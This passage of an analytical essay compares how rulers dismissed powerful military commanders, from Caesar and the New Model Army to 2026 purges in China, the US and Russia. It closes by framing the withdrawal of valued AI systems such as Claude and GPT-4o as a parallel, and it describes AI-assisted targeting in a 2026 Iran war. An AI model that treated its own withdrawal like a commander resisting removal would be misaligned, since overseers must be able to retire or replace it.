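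Eleven commanders held the same post and eight had been promoted. Two had retired, one had died in combat and another in an accident. McMahon and Slantchev could not trace the remaining four. Even if Saddam purged all four, he kept 19 of the 25 who were still alive, or 76 per cent. McMahon and Slantchev call the evidence "only suggestive", but it counts against the idea that he purged his wartime commanders as a group.

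Two well-known cases look different. Adnan Khairallah, Saddam's defence minister, cousin and brother-in-law, was popular in the army. He died in a helicopter crash in May 1989. The government blamed a sandstorm, but many Iraqis suspected Saddam of arranging the crash, and no public evidence shows which account is true. McMahon and Slantchev's list includes the defence minister, so the accidental death they count is probably his. General Maher Abd al-Rashid, whose daughter had married Saddam's son Qusay, commanded a corps in the recapture of the Faw peninsula in April 1988. He reportedly lost his command soon after the war and spent time under house arrest.

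Counting Khairallah as a victim changes the total only slightly. If Saddam also purged the four untraced officers, he still kept 19 of the 26 who had survived the fighting, or 73 per cent. But the count treats every officer alike, and a ruler who fears popular generals can remove the two or three with a following and keep competent men whom the public hardly knows. The tally is good evidence of Saddam's general policy, while the stories of proven officers whom he sidelined may be better evidence of how he treated famous ones. James Quinlivan's account of coup-proofing in the Middle East, which emphasises family and sectarian ties, also fits a ruler who kept many professionals in post but watched them closely.

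McMahon and Slantchev also followed the officers for only a few years. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so Saddam soon had a new reason to keep experienced commanders. Staying in a post does not prove that an officer kept his influence. Sudduth writes that Saddam decided on the invasion without seriously consulting his senior officers, having already removed anyone who could punish him for failure. Saddam lost the war but stayed in power for more than a decade.

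### Zhang, George and Syrskyi

China, the United States and Ukraine each removed a very senior officer in 2026. China's defence ministry announced on 24 January that General Zhang Youxia was under investigation. Zhang was the country's highest-ranking general and a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The ministry accused him of violating laws and political discipline but gave no details. Since 2022, President Xi Jinping has removed five of the six generals on the commission, including Zhang.

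Sudduth considers Xi's motive unclear, since Zhang had seemed to be a close ally. She suggests that an officer with his reputation could have built a following if he had stayed long in a powerful post, even if he showed no sign of disloyalty. The accusation of corruption or indiscipline may also be true, but outsiders cannot check it. No open revolt had followed by the time she wrote in March, which on her theory suggests Xi was already secure.

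Zhang was one of the few Chinese commanders with substantial combat experience, from the border fighting with Vietnam between 1979 and 1989. General Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of the commission's joint staff department, also had frontline experience and was purged with him. Sudduth thinks that losing such men makes China less ready for a major war, but that Xi may also take more risks if nobody around him can punish him for failure. She notes that Chinese leaders promoted more officers with combat experience after the American bombing of their embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when they expected to face a stronger enemy. The purge could therefore mean that Xi does not plan a major war soon, or that he worries more about his generals than about being ready for war.

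Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth forced General Randy George, the US Army's chief of staff, into immediate retirement on 2 April 2026, during the war with Iran. Just Security describes the public explanations for this and similar removals as sparse and general. In Axios' *Hegseth's wartime firing of top generals stuns officials*, two unnamed officials attribute the firing to a clash of personalities, not a dispute over the Army's direction. One of them called the firing "insane" and may not have described its motives fairly.

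George did not command the troops fighting Iran. His job was to prepare the Army and provide the forces and equipment needed for the fighting, and a third official complained that he had been doing exactly that. His case is therefore more an example of interrupting support for a war than of dismissing the commander who is winning it. General Christopher LaNeve, the vice chief of staff and a former aide to Hegseth, took over temporarily. The removals continued, and in June General Christopher Donahue lost command of the Army's forces in Europe and Africa.

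Just Security lists 25 senior officers removed or replaced since January 2025, including lawyers, a chaplain and the head of the Coast Guard. Together they had served for more than 900 years, but that total is a poor measure of how much ability the armed forces lost, because their successors also had long careers. It would be better to compare each officer's experience with the successor's. Just Security is more persuasive when it warns that unexplained removals could make other officers reluctant to give honest advice, though it offers no direct evidence that this has happened.

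Sudduth's theory does not fit the American case well. She studies dictators, who can provoke a coup by dismissing a commander, whereas an American president does not have to wait until the Army is weak. A dismissal can still reduce experience and trust, and a government that does not fear a coup may notice the loss less.

General Oleksandr Syrskyi lost his post as Ukraine's commander-in-chief to Mykhailo Drapatyi in summer 2026, two years after succeeding Zaluzhnyi. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, links the change to a dispute within the government, though many people had also criticised Syrskyi's generalship. Both explanations could be true, and it is hard to know which mattered more without a detailed account from those involved.

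### Russia's field commanders and its General Staff

Russia has also dismissed many wartime commanders, but no member of the General Staff, which planned the invasion and runs the war, lost his post in four years. The Modern War Institute summarises a study by the research organisation CNA, which assembled data on every Russian general and admiral of the past quarter century and reviewed public dismissals up to the beginning of 2026. Theatre and service commanders were dismissed in waves in 2022 and 2023, and dismissals then continued steadily in smaller numbers. From spring 2024, a purge removed nearly all the senior leadership of the Defence Ministry.

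Performance alone cannot easily explain this difference. The General Staff was responsible for the failed plan to take Kyiv, and its chief, Valery Gerasimov, had also commanded the whole operation since January 2023. The institute suggests that President Vladimir Putin protects Gerasimov for political reasons and that Gerasimov protects his deputies. It also mentions rumours that other generals have secretly taken over running the war, but considers the sources unreliable. If the rumours were true, Putin would have taken away Gerasimov's authority but left him his title.

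*Commanders of Putin's Long War* (Baev, 2024) describes Gerasimov as unpopular with officers who have fought in Ukraine. This could make him safer for Putin, since an unpopular general would struggle to lead a coup. General Sergei Surovikin had a much better reputation and lost his command after the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in June 2023. The contrast between them fits the idea that Putin fears popularity more than failure, but Surovikin may have been removed because of the mutiny rather than his reputation.

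Baev also notes that successful Russian generals receive little official praise. The names of many commanders are hard to find, which he attributes to the Kremlin's fear of creating military heroes. Machiavelli's prince had to belittle a general after the victory, whereas the Kremlin prevents its generals from receiving much credit in the first place by keeping them obscure. This may make them easier to dismiss, since few people will protest the removal of someone they have never heard of. Their obscurity also makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether Putin is removing the right people.

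Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu was too well known for this treatment. He had his own supporters and a long political career, and Baev thinks Putin saw him as a possible risk. In May 2024 Putin made him secretary of the Security Council, an honourable but less powerful post, and did not let him take his loyal staff. The authorities arrested several of his former deputies for corruption. They did not arrest Shoigu, but he lost the people and money that had made him powerful.

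### Finding a successor

The Modern War Institute article concludes that good senior officers are extremely hard to find but that "no one is individually irreplaceable". This claim is easier to accept about one officer than about a whole generation. An army can fill a post within hours, but the new commander needs experience of similar operations, knowledge of the war, and subordinates who trust him. Just Security points out that a state can buy weapons and teach doctrine in staff colleges, but officers gain experience of large operations only by directing them.

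Long wars help solve this problem because they train many commanders at once. Ukraine could choose its third commander-in-chief from officers who had been fighting a full-scale invasion for more than four years. China has no such pool of officers. An officer who was 22 when the border fighting with Vietnam ended turned 59 in 2026, so most of the remaining veterans are close to retirement, and Xi cannot replace Zhang's experience by promoting a younger man.

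Repeated removals can also leave fewer experienced successors. LaNeve could replace George because he was already vice chief of staff, but he had that job only because General James Mingus had left it suddenly in February. After several changes in a row, the deputies are new as well, even if each change may look manageable when an experienced deputy steps up. A government that wants to be able to dismiss its commanders therefore has to keep training people for the posts below them and keep those people in place long enough to learn.

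It can also help the army if a dismissed commander is still available to be recalled. Konstantin Rokossovsky spent part of Stalin's purge in prison, but Stalin released him and gave him another command, and he later led Soviet forces at Stalingrad and Kursk. Tukhachevsky could not be recalled when Germany invaded because he had been dead for four years.

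## When the army refused or took power

Julius Caesar marched into Italy in 49 BC rather than give up his command. The English Parliament's army refused to disband in 1647 and later expelled the members who opposed it. In the 1930s officers overthrew the governments of both Bolivia and Paraguay, which had just fought each other. George Washington's officers had similar grievances in 1783, but he talked them out of defying Congress and went home. These cases can be compared by who gave the order, who paid and supplied the troops, what the commander could expect if he obeyed, and what other force the government had.

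### Caesar's disputed command

Caesar had governed Gaul since 58 BC. The people gave him Cisalpine Gaul (northern Italy) and Illyricum for five years with three legions, and the Senate added Transalpine Gaul and another legion, according to Key to Umbria's *Caesar's Earlier Career*. A law of 55 BC extended his command. By 50 BC he had conquered the rest of Gaul and commanded about ten legions.

No ancient writer says when Caesar's extended command ended. Most scholars put it at the end of 49 BC until Theodor Mommsen argued in 1857 for 1 March 49, as *Hirschfeld and Judeich on the Lex Pompeia Licinia* recounts. In 1904 Otto Hirschfeld argued that the law had not expressly secured the command beyond 1 March 50. *The Terminal Date of Caesar's Gallic Proconsulate* defends a date close to Mommsen's, 28 February 49, and another view is that there was never an exact date.

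Romans also disagreed about how long Caesar had the right to stay, whereas Churchill knew exactly when his Parliament would expire. In a letter to his friend Atticus, quoted by Bringmann, Cicero imagined telling Caesar that he had held his province for ten years, a term he had granted himself "by force and faction", and that his time was up. Caesar relied on another law, passed in 52 BC, that allowed him to stand for a second consulship without coming to Rome. He took this to mean that he could keep his province and army until he was elected.

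The authority of the Senate's order to disband was also in dispute. In December 50 BC, the Senate reportedly voted 370 to 22 that Caesar and his rival Pompey should both give up their commands, but the vote had no effect. At the start of January, it voted that Caesar must dismiss his army by a fixed date or become a public enemy. Two tribunes, officials who could veto such measures, blocked this. On 7 January the Senate passed its emergency decree, which called on the magistrates to protect the state, and the tribunes fled to Caesar. He could then tell his soldiers that he was defending the tribunes' rights against a small group of his enemies.

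### What Caesar would have lost

Historians have often explained Caesar's refusal to give up his command by his fear of a trial. A governor could not be prosecuted while in office, so moving directly from his province to the consulship would have kept him safe. The biographer Suetonius, writing about a century and a half later, reports the view that Caesar started the war to avoid punishment for what he had done as consul in 59 BC, and says Cato had long threatened to prosecute him. Suetonius also quotes Asinius Pollio, an officer who heard Caesar speak over the dead at Pharsalus in 48 BC. Caesar said his enemies had wanted this, and would have convicted him despite his victories if he had not turned to his army for help.

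Morstein-Marx (2007), in *Caesar's Alleged Fear of Prosecution and His "Ratio Absentis"*, argues that a trial was never a realistic way to stop Caesar from becoming consul again. An attack on his acts in 59 BC would have threatened everyone who had benefited from his laws, including Pompey. The Senate had decreed a total of 55 days of public thanksgiving for his victories in Gaul, which would have made it hard to convict him for how he fought there. Some Romans expected a trial with armed men around the court, like that of the politician Milo in 52 BC. But Pompey had brought soldiers into the city that year only after months of rioting, and the crowd had hated Milo but admired Caesar.

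Morstein-Marx thinks Caesar's remark at Pharsalus was meant to blame his enemies for the dead, and is therefore poor evidence of what he had expected beforehand. He also points out that Caesar never mentions a planned prosecution in his own history of the civil war, although it would have helped his case. The opening of that history seems to be missing, but Caesar defends himself at several later points without raising the subject. Caesar's offers during the crisis also suggest that he was willing to accept some risk of a trial. In late January 49, with the war already under way, he offered to hand over his provinces and canvass in Rome in person if, among other terms, Pompey left for Spain. Handing over the provinces would have ended Caesar's immunity before the election.

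If Morstein-Marx is right, Caesar could have stayed loyal without going into exile, but he stood to lose his army, his best chance of a second consulship and some of his standing, while Pompey kept an army. In McMahon and Slantchev's terms, staying loyal was worth less to Caesar than he thought he deserved, but much more than nothing. A general in that position rebels only if he has a good chance of winning.

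### Caesar's soldiers and the Senate's

The public treasury had paid for some of Caesar's legions since 56 BC, but he had raised many of them on his own initiative and could reward them with the plunder of Gaul. According to Suetonius, he doubled their pay, though the date is uncertain. The Senate had no regular system for giving land to discharged soldiers, who depended on their general's political success to get it. Caesar's men might wait years for farms if he came home as a private citizen.

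The soldiers also seem to have believed in Caesar, and some reportedly offered to serve without pay. But Caesar himself is the main source for their enthusiasm, and his most senior officer, Titus Labienus, went over to Pompey. One of Caesar's legions mutinied later in 49 BC, and several more mutinied in 47 BC to demand discharge and the rewards he had promised.

The government had few troops in Italy. Pompey controlled a strong army, but it was in Spain. In Italy he had two legions of doubtful loyalty, which Caesar had recently handed over, and whatever recruits he could raise. Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the boundary of his province, on 11 January with a single legion. Pompey and the consuls left Rome eight or nine days later, and Caesar took the town of Corfinium on 21 February, according to Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic*. The commander there was Lucius Domitius Ahenobarbus, whom the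 Senate had chosen to succeed Caesar in Transalpine Gaul without making sure that he could take command. His own soldiers handed him over to Caesar, who let him go.

### Pompey's dismissal of his army in 62 BC

Thirteen years earlier Pompey had been in a stronger position than Caesar. He landed at Brundisium in southern Italy in late 62 BC after defeating King Mithridates of Pontus and taking over much of the Near East. No army in Italy could have stopped him from marching on Rome, and some people in the city expected him to try. Instead, he sent his soldiers home and asked them to return for his triumph, the official victory parade.

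Pompey's soldiers had less reason to resist disbandment than an unpaid army would, because he had already given each man at least 1,500 denarii from the spoils, more than ten years' ordinary pay. He expected the triumph, enormous prestige and the Senate's approval of his arrangements in the East. He had no excuse to keep his army, since the government had crushed Catiline's rebellion at the start of the year. Nobody had tried to humiliate him or appointed a rival to take his troops.

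The Senate treated Pompey badly after he dismissed his troops. It let him hold his triumph in 61 BC, but his opponents held up land for his veterans and approval of his eastern settlement. He got them only in 59, after allying himself with Caesar, who as consul forced the laws through. The Senate had saved some land and money, but it had shown later generals that they might lose their bargaining power when they dismissed their troops. Caesar had seen this at first hand. It cannot be shown that Pompey's treatment decided Caesar's actions in 49 BC, but it made the Senate's promises less believable.

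### Parliament's plan to disband the New Model Army

In 1647 the English Parliament faced a similar problem with the New Model Army, which it had formed in 1645 under Sir Thomas Fairfax. The army had beaten King Charles I by the summer of 1646. A group led by Denzil Holles then gained control of the House of Commons. They wanted a Presbyterian national church and an early settlement with the King, and they distrusted an army in which many soldiers belonged to independent congregations.

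In February and March 1647 Parliament voted to send 12,600 men to Ireland, keep 6,400 horsemen and about 10,000 infantry in England, and discharge the rest (Firth 1901, *Politics and the Army in the English Civil War Part 1*). The Commons also used the reorganisation to get rid of senior officers. Fairfax kept his command by a majority of only 12 votes. Three days later the Commons decided that no other officer should rank above colonel and that no member of Parliament should hold a command, which would have removed Oliver Cromwell, the army's lieutenant-general.

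Parliament owed its land forces at least £2.8 million by January 1647, according to Matthews (2012) in *'A Storme Out of Wales'*. From March the main tax was supposed to bring in £60,000 a month, so clearing the debt would have taken all the revenue from that tax for almost four years.

Parliament owed money to the New Model Army and other forces. It owed the New Model's infantry 18 weeks' pay and its cavalry 42 weeks' pay, according to the RAPC Association's *Notes on Army Pay 1642 to 1711*. The usual rates were 8 pence a day for an infantryman and 2 shillings (24 pence) for a cavalryman, who had to feed his horse. Parliament offered eight weeks' pay on disbandment.

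| | Infantryman | Cavalryman |
|---|---|---|
| Owed to each man | £4 4s | £29 8s |
| Parliament's offer | £1 17s 4d | £5 12s |
| Share of the debt covered | 44% | 19% |

At the New Model Army's planned strength of 14,400 infantry and 6,600 cavalry, Parliament would have owed its ordinary soldiers about £250,000. Parliament's offer would have given them about £64,000, leaving a shortfall of some £190,000. These rough figures leave out the officers, the dragoons and any debts from service before 1645. Parliament had recently agreed to pay its Scottish allies £400,000 for their army's expenses, and Londoners had lent £200,000 to get the Scots to leave, according to The History of London's *Towards the second Civil War*. With another loan of about £200,000, Parliament could have paid the ordinary soldiers what it owed them for their service in the New Model Army.

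Money alone may not have been enough to satisfy the New Model Army. The historian Ian Gentles, interviewed by Willes in *Ian Gentles on The New Model Army*, thinks lack of pay explains "very little" of the army's radicalism. Parliament had paid the soldiers almost in full for the six months before April 1647, so most of the arrears came from earlier service. Gentles accepts that the soldiers worried they would never receive these arrears, but he gives more weight to Parliament's religious policy and its attacks on their honour.

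The soldiers' petition of March 1647 supports parts of both explanations. They wanted an audit of what Parliament owed them and payment before they disbanded. They wanted legal protection, because people were suing soldiers for horses they had taken during the war. They also asked not to be conscripted for service abroad, and requested support for the wounded and the families of the dead, and enough money to pay for their lodgings until they disbanded. They did not ask for any change in the government. On 30 March the Commons declared that anyone who went on promoting the petition was an enemy of the state, which gave the soldiers a grievance that back pay could not settle.

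### How the soldiers organised

McClellan's soldiers in 1862 were angry but had no organisation of their own, whereas the New Model's cavalry began electing representatives, known as Agitators, in April 1647. At the end of that month, three troopers brought Parliament a letter from eight regiments. The infantry soon followed, and every foot soldier gave fourpence, half a day's pay, towards the cost of a meeting. Informants in London sent the Agitators news of Parliament's votes. The Agitators planned to get a printing press, secure the artillery at Oxford and seize the money meant for paying off the first regiment. The cavalry led throughout. They were owed the most, and Gentles also describes them as coming from a higher social class than the infantry, many of whom were conscripts.

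The officers followed their men in resisting disbandment. Parliament had scheduled Fairfax's own infantry regiment to disband first, on 1 June. On 29 May Fairfax's council of officers, faced with a petition from the Agitators, voted 84 to 7 to gather the army in one place. Parliament's commissioners arrived at Chelmsford with the money two days later, about two hours after the regiment had marched off. When officers went after the men with Parliament's latest votes, some soldiers asked them why they had brought their "two-penny pamphlets". Others told their officers to go to Chelmsford themselves, where there was enough money to disband them, according to British History Online's *Historical Collections*.

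The commissioners reported that many of the men said they wanted only money and would have settled for four months' pay (about 17 weeks), nearly everything the infantry were owed. The men may have been saying what the paymasters wanted to hear, and the claim came from a single infantry regiment. Still, it suggests that a better offer in the spring might have separated the infantry from the more political cavalry.

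On 3 June about 500 horsemen under George Joyce, a very junior officer, seized the King at Holdenby House. The next day the Commons considered a fuller law protecting soldiers from prosecution, but it was too late. On 5 June the army pledged not to disband until Parliament had dealt with its grievances, as History Today's *New Model Army Sign Solemn Engagement* describes. Nine days later the army declared that it was "not a mere mercenary army, hired to serve any arbitrary power of a state".

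Cromwell's enemies accused him of organising all this while promising Parliament that the army would obey, but Firth rejects the accusation. In May Cromwell had urged the officers to make the best of Parliament's offer and warned them that if its authority collapsed, "nothing can follow but confusion". Radicals who later quarrelled with him, and so had no reason to flatter him, complained that he had held back until he was in danger of imprisonment. He left London for the army at about the time Joyce reached the King. Firth thinks he had probably approved of Joyce guarding the King but not of taking him away. Fairfax told Parliament that he was "forced to yield something out of order" to prevent worse disorder. Even if both generals had chosen to obey Parliament, that alone would not have disbanded the army.

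### Parliament's other forces and the army's seizure of power

Holles and his allies looked for other troops. They had supporters on the committee that ran London's militia, and they were negotiating for a Scottish army. The Northern Army under Sydenham Poyntz was outside Fairfax's command, but in July its soldiers arrested Poyntz and joined the New Model. In August the New Model occupied London without a battle.

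Parliament could not easily force the army to submit by withholding its pay either, because unpaid soldiers took food and lodging from civilians, a practice called free quarter. Civilians who were feeding soldiers resented paying tax for them as well, and the shortage of tax money led to more free quarter. In December 1647 Fairfax asked Parliament to increase the tax from £60,000 to £100,000 a month. The Commons offered instead to cancel three of the nine months' tax that the counties owed if they paid the other six by 15 January. According to Matthews, no county had the money ready by then.

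In 1648 the army won a second civil war, partly against unpaid parliamentary soldiers who had rebelled in south Wales. When the Commons voted on 5 December to keep negotiating with the King, the army's leaders decided to act. The next day Colonel Thomas Pride stood at the door of the House with soldiers and a list of names. They arrested about 45 members and turned many others away. The remaining members, known as the Rump, put the King on trial, and he was executed in January 1649. *England's freedom, soldiers' rights*, from Britain's National Archives, describes the purge as force against a Parliament that wanted to disband the army. Disbandment had been the original quarrel, but by December 1648 the officers' more immediate fear was that Parliament would restore a king they blamed for the second war.

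Cromwell became commander-in-chief in 1650, when Fairfax resigned. On 20 April 1653 he brought musketeers into the House of Commons and dissolved the Rump Parliament, which had been debating a bill for new elections. Parliament had no other army to defend it, since the New Model had beaten or absorbed all its rivals. Cromwell took the bill with him and no copy survives, so historians still argue about what he objected to in it. He was head of state by the end of the year.

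The army was disbanded after the King's son returned as Charles II in 1660. General George Monck, who commanded the troops in Scotland, had prepared for the return in secret, and Gentles believes his officers would have risen against him if they had known. At least 30 per cent of the army's officers left that year because they would not recognise the King, giving up any hope of their back pay. Some men, then, cared more about their cause than about their pay. The new Parliament raised money to pay off most of the regiments, which disbanded peacefully. This suggests that Parliament might have disbanded the army peacefully in 1647 if it had had money and a cooperative general, although by 1660 the army was also divided and the public was tired of military rule.

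### Coups on both sides of the Chaco War

Bolivia and Paraguay fought from 1932 to 1935 over the Chaco, a dry lowland region between them. Paraguay won, and within 15 months officers had overthrown the governments of both countries.

By November 1934 the Bolivian army had suffered a series of disasters under General Enrique Peñaranda. President Daniel Salamanca travelled to the army's headquarters at Villamontes to replace him with General José Lanza. On 27 November troops surrounded the house where Salamanca was staying, and officers made him resign in favour of his vice president. Peñaranda kept his command.

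Salamanca had the legal authority to dismiss the officers and an excellent military reason to do so, but he had put himself in their power. They controlled the only large force within reach, and the front depended on them. Lincoln, by contrast, had dismissed McClellan from a distance, through an envoy. The threat from Paraguay did not restrain the Bolivian officers, contrary to a simple reading of McMahon and Slantchev's model, perhaps because Peñaranda was about to lose his post and could expect to take most of the blame for the defeats. He and his colleagues then had to fight the Paraguayans themselves, and they held Villamontes in early 1935.

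Paraguay's commander in the Chaco War, General José Félix Estigarribia, had beaten Bolivia, a much larger country, and worked well with President Eusebio Ayala. The fighting stopped in June 1935. On 17 February 1936 officers in the capital, Asunción, overthrew Ayala and made Colonel Rafael Franco president. They arrested Estigarribia and later sent him into exile.

Franco was also a war hero, and Ayala had recently exiled him for criticizing the government. Many veterans thought Ayala had given away too much in the peace talks. They were also angry that he had awarded Estigarribia a pension of 1,500 gold pesos a year while refusing to fund pensions for disabled soldiers. A theory of victorious commanders would imply that Ayala should fear Estigarribia. The pension may have helped keep Estigarribia loyal, but it gave other officers a grievance, and they removed both men.

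The two coups show that officers can overthrow their government without winning a war, and that the general who wins a war is not necessarily the one who threatens the government. Victory still mattered in Paraguay, where it gave Franco and other officers a following, and they returned from the front with their complaints unanswered. Bolivia's officers acted because defeat had put their careers at risk. In both countries the officers had a grievance, and no other troops could protect the president. Those conditions explain the two coups better than victory does, although the sample is only two countries, both exhausted by the same war.

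Estigarribia later returned, won the 1939 presidential election and died in an air crash the next year. Peñaranda, the losing commander, became president of Bolivia in 1940.

### Rebels who win a war and form the government

The guardianship dilemma assumes that rulers and officers are different people. When rebels win a civil war, they usually replace the old army with their own fighters, and their commanders become ministers and generals. The new ruler has no separate civilian group behind him that needs protection from the army. If he dismisses a famous commander, he breaks up the group that brought him to power.

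Meng and Paine (2022), in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, compared African authoritarian regimes founded by victorious rebels with other African authoritarian regimes from 1960 to 2017. The rebel regimes seldom collapsed and had fewer coups than the others. To see whether leaders were sharing power, Meng and Paine checked whether each regime had a minister of defence, since a ruler who leaves that post empty or holds it himself gives the army less influence. Rebel regimes were more likely to appoint a defence minister, usually a high-ranking member of the rebellion.

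Meng and Paine attribute the difference to what happens during the fighting. A rebel leader has to give his commanders real authority or he will lose. During a long war, the leader and his commanders learn whether they can trust one another, so a promise to share power afterwards is believable. By this argument, delegating authority can make rebel commanders less of a threat to their leader. Other dictators inherit officers whom they did not choose and may fear, and bringing them into the government gives them a better opportunity to seize it.

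The comparison does not prove that sharing power caused the stability. Movements that survive a long war and win it are probably united and well organised to begin with, while quarrelsome ones break up before they can win. A secure leader may also find it easier to appoint a defence minister. The appointments that Meng and Paine offer as evidence fit their account of how the regimes lasted, but would also fit the view that cohesive movements produce both trust and stability.

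The arrangement can fail when a leader turns on his former comrades. After Algeria's war of independence from France, Houari Boumédiène, who commanded the main rebel army, helped Ahmed Ben Bella become the country's first president and became his defence minister. In 1965 Ben Bella tried to reduce the influence of Boumédiène's allies, and Boumédiène overthrew him. In November 2017 President Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe dismissed his vice president, Emmerson Mnangagwa, another veteran of the country's liberation war. The army, commanded by a former guerrilla, confined Mugabe to his house, and he resigned within a week. Both regimes survived their founders' removal, so a rebel regime may be stable even when its commanders are almost impossible to dismiss.

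### The officers at Newburgh

By early 1783 the American Continental Army had won its war but was still camped near Newburgh, New York, waiting for a peace treaty. Congress had the right to disband the army but no power to raise taxes, so it depended on the states for money. Many soldiers had gone months without pay. In 1780 Congress had promised officers half pay for life if they served until the end of the war, and the officers now doubted they would receive it. A delegation took their complaints to Philadelphia that winter and came back without a settlement.

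On 10 March an anonymous letter called the officers to a meeting the next day. Its author, later identified as Major John Armstrong, an aide to General Horatio Gates, told them to stop sending Congress humble petitions. He suggested that if peace came, they should refuse to lay down their arms until Congress had met their demands. If the war went on, they should withdraw into the wilderness and leave the country undefended. Congress had no other army to use against them.

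Washington condemned the unauthorised meeting and called an official one for 15 March, which gave the officers four days to calm down. They did not expect him to attend, but he came and read them a speech. He called the anonymous proposals shocking, appealed to their honour and promised to press their case with Congress. He then took out a letter from a congressman and had trouble reading it, so he put on spectacles that few of them had seen him wear. According to a later recollection, he apologised for having grown "almost blind in the service of my country". Some officers wept. After he left, the officers voted to trust Congress and rejected the anonymous letter.

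The story of the spectacles comes from men who admired Washington, and his exact words are uncertain. Historians also disagree about whether anyone at Newburgh seriously planned a coup or the officers were only bargaining hard, though even a refusal to disband would have resembled the English army's first step in 1647. Some politicians who wanted a federal tax had hoped to use the army's anger to frighten Congress and the states, and Alexander Hamilton had advised Washington in February to guide that anger. Washington warned him afterwards that an army was "a dangerous instrument to play with".

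Congress helped by improving its offer on 22 March, when it voted to give the officers five years' full pay instead of half pay for life, though in interest-bearing certificates rather than cash. In June, before the final treaty, it sent most of the soldiers home on leave with promissory notes for three months' pay and let them keep their muskets. This got rid of the army quickly and cheaply, but it treated the men poorly, and many sold their notes for a fraction of their value.

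The same month, several hundred soldiers surrounded the building in Philadelphia where Congress was meeting and demanded their pay. Congress had little force of its own and relied on Washington to protect it from his army. Pennsylvania's leaders would not call out the militia, so Congress moved to Princeton. Washington sent troops to Philadelphia, but the mutiny had collapsed by the time they arrived.

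Washington resigned his commission on 23 December 1783 in front of about twenty members of Congress at Annapolis. The resignation is famous as proof that he did not want to rule. It was less risky for the republic than the meeting in March, because by December he had very few soldiers left and the British had gone. It had lasting value as an example because Washington went back to private life before anyone tried to remove him and returned to power in 1789 through an election.

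Washington had a comfortable alternative to power. He owned a large estate in Virginia and had asked for no salary during the war, so unpaid salaries did not threaten him as they did his officers. He also faced no charges, whereas Caesar's enemies wanted to end his career. These circumstances made obedience easier, but they do not fully explain Washington's choice, because many rich and honoured men have wanted to rule.

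Other conditions would have limited what Washington could do if he had chosen differently. The promise of half pay covered only the officers, so ordinary soldiers had much less reason to fight their own states over it, and many wanted to go home. The army already struggled to feed itself, and a march on Congress would not have brought it money because the treasury was empty. The states also had their own governments and militias, so taking Philadelphia would not have given him control of the country.

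There is stronger evidence that Washington's choice prevented the army from refusing to disband than that it prevented a military dictatorship. The officers were ready to defy Congress and changed course within an hour of hearing him. In 1647 Cromwell had also urged his officers to accept Parliament's terms, but the ordinary soldiers had already organised themselves and he ended up following them. Washington spoke to his officers before they had elected leaders or involved the ordinary soldiers. If he had supported Armstrong's letter, or merely stayed away from the meeting, Congress would have had to settle on the officers' terms or find another general whom they would obey. Armstrong was an aide to Gates, the next most senior officer in the camp.

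## Attempts so far to withdraw valued AI systems

As far as anyone has reported, no government has given an AI system command authority over its forces, so none has had to take that authority back. The closest cases are two withdrawals of systems that people relied on or liked. In 2026 the US government ordered its armed forces to stop using Claude, made by the American company Anthropic, just before a war in which those forces used it to help find targets. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model that some users were deeply attached to, and brought it back within days.

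### What armed forces use AI for

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Patricia Brennan, a serving US Air Force officer. They relied on Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets in order of priority. Analysts used Claude within Maven to identify possible targets from data drawn from satellite images and drone footage, according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Israel has used similar targeting systems, called Gospel and Lavender, for years.

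Officers still approve the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and directed the campaign, said in March that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", as DefenseScoop reported. Other commanders distinguish between AI that supports the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it, and AI that controls it, according to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it*. These are official assurances about secret operations, but no published account of the war contradicts them.

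How much human approval adds is less clear. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian naval unit. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, based on Bloomberg's reporting, says an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. The site was entered into Maven with the old label, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Officials told Bloomberg that some of Cooper's staff had relied too much on Maven, according to NDTV's *'Human Pulled The Trigger, Machine Helped'*.

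The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so outsiders cannot tell how closely anyone examined the recommendation. Database errors also led to mistaken strikes before armies had AI. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators now have very little time to review each target. Even if officers approved every recommendation, Maven would only be choosing targets within a campaign that people had planned, not setting the aims of the war or giving orders to units.

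### Who credits AI with success

American commanders have given AI much credit, mostly for speed. Cooper said it did in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who leads the Air Force's special operations, said threat warnings now reached aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes, which made the crews safer. Cooper also claimed his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days.

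Suppliers stand to gain from such claims. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in March that he did not want American troops to lose important tools in the middle of a war. His statement implies that Claude mattered to the troops, but not that it was winning the war.

Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the speed and number of strikes with victory. By July Cooper had reportedly told Washington that his forces had hit most of the targets on their list. Yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz, and American support for the war was falling. The number of targets struck measures how busy the forces were. Nobody has published an estimate of how the campaign would have gone without AI.

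Officials credited Claude's users, and AI in general, with fast work in a war that the country had not clearly won. Cooper did not name any particular system in March. If the public believes that "AI" helped, a government can replace one model with another without seeming to dismiss a hero. This affects how well the Claude case tests the removal of a successful commander.

### The quarrel over Claude's contract

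Anthropic had supplied the US government and military since 2024 and was the first advanced AI company whose tools agencies used for classified work. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it did not intend to use AI for either purpose but would not accept the restrictions, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026).

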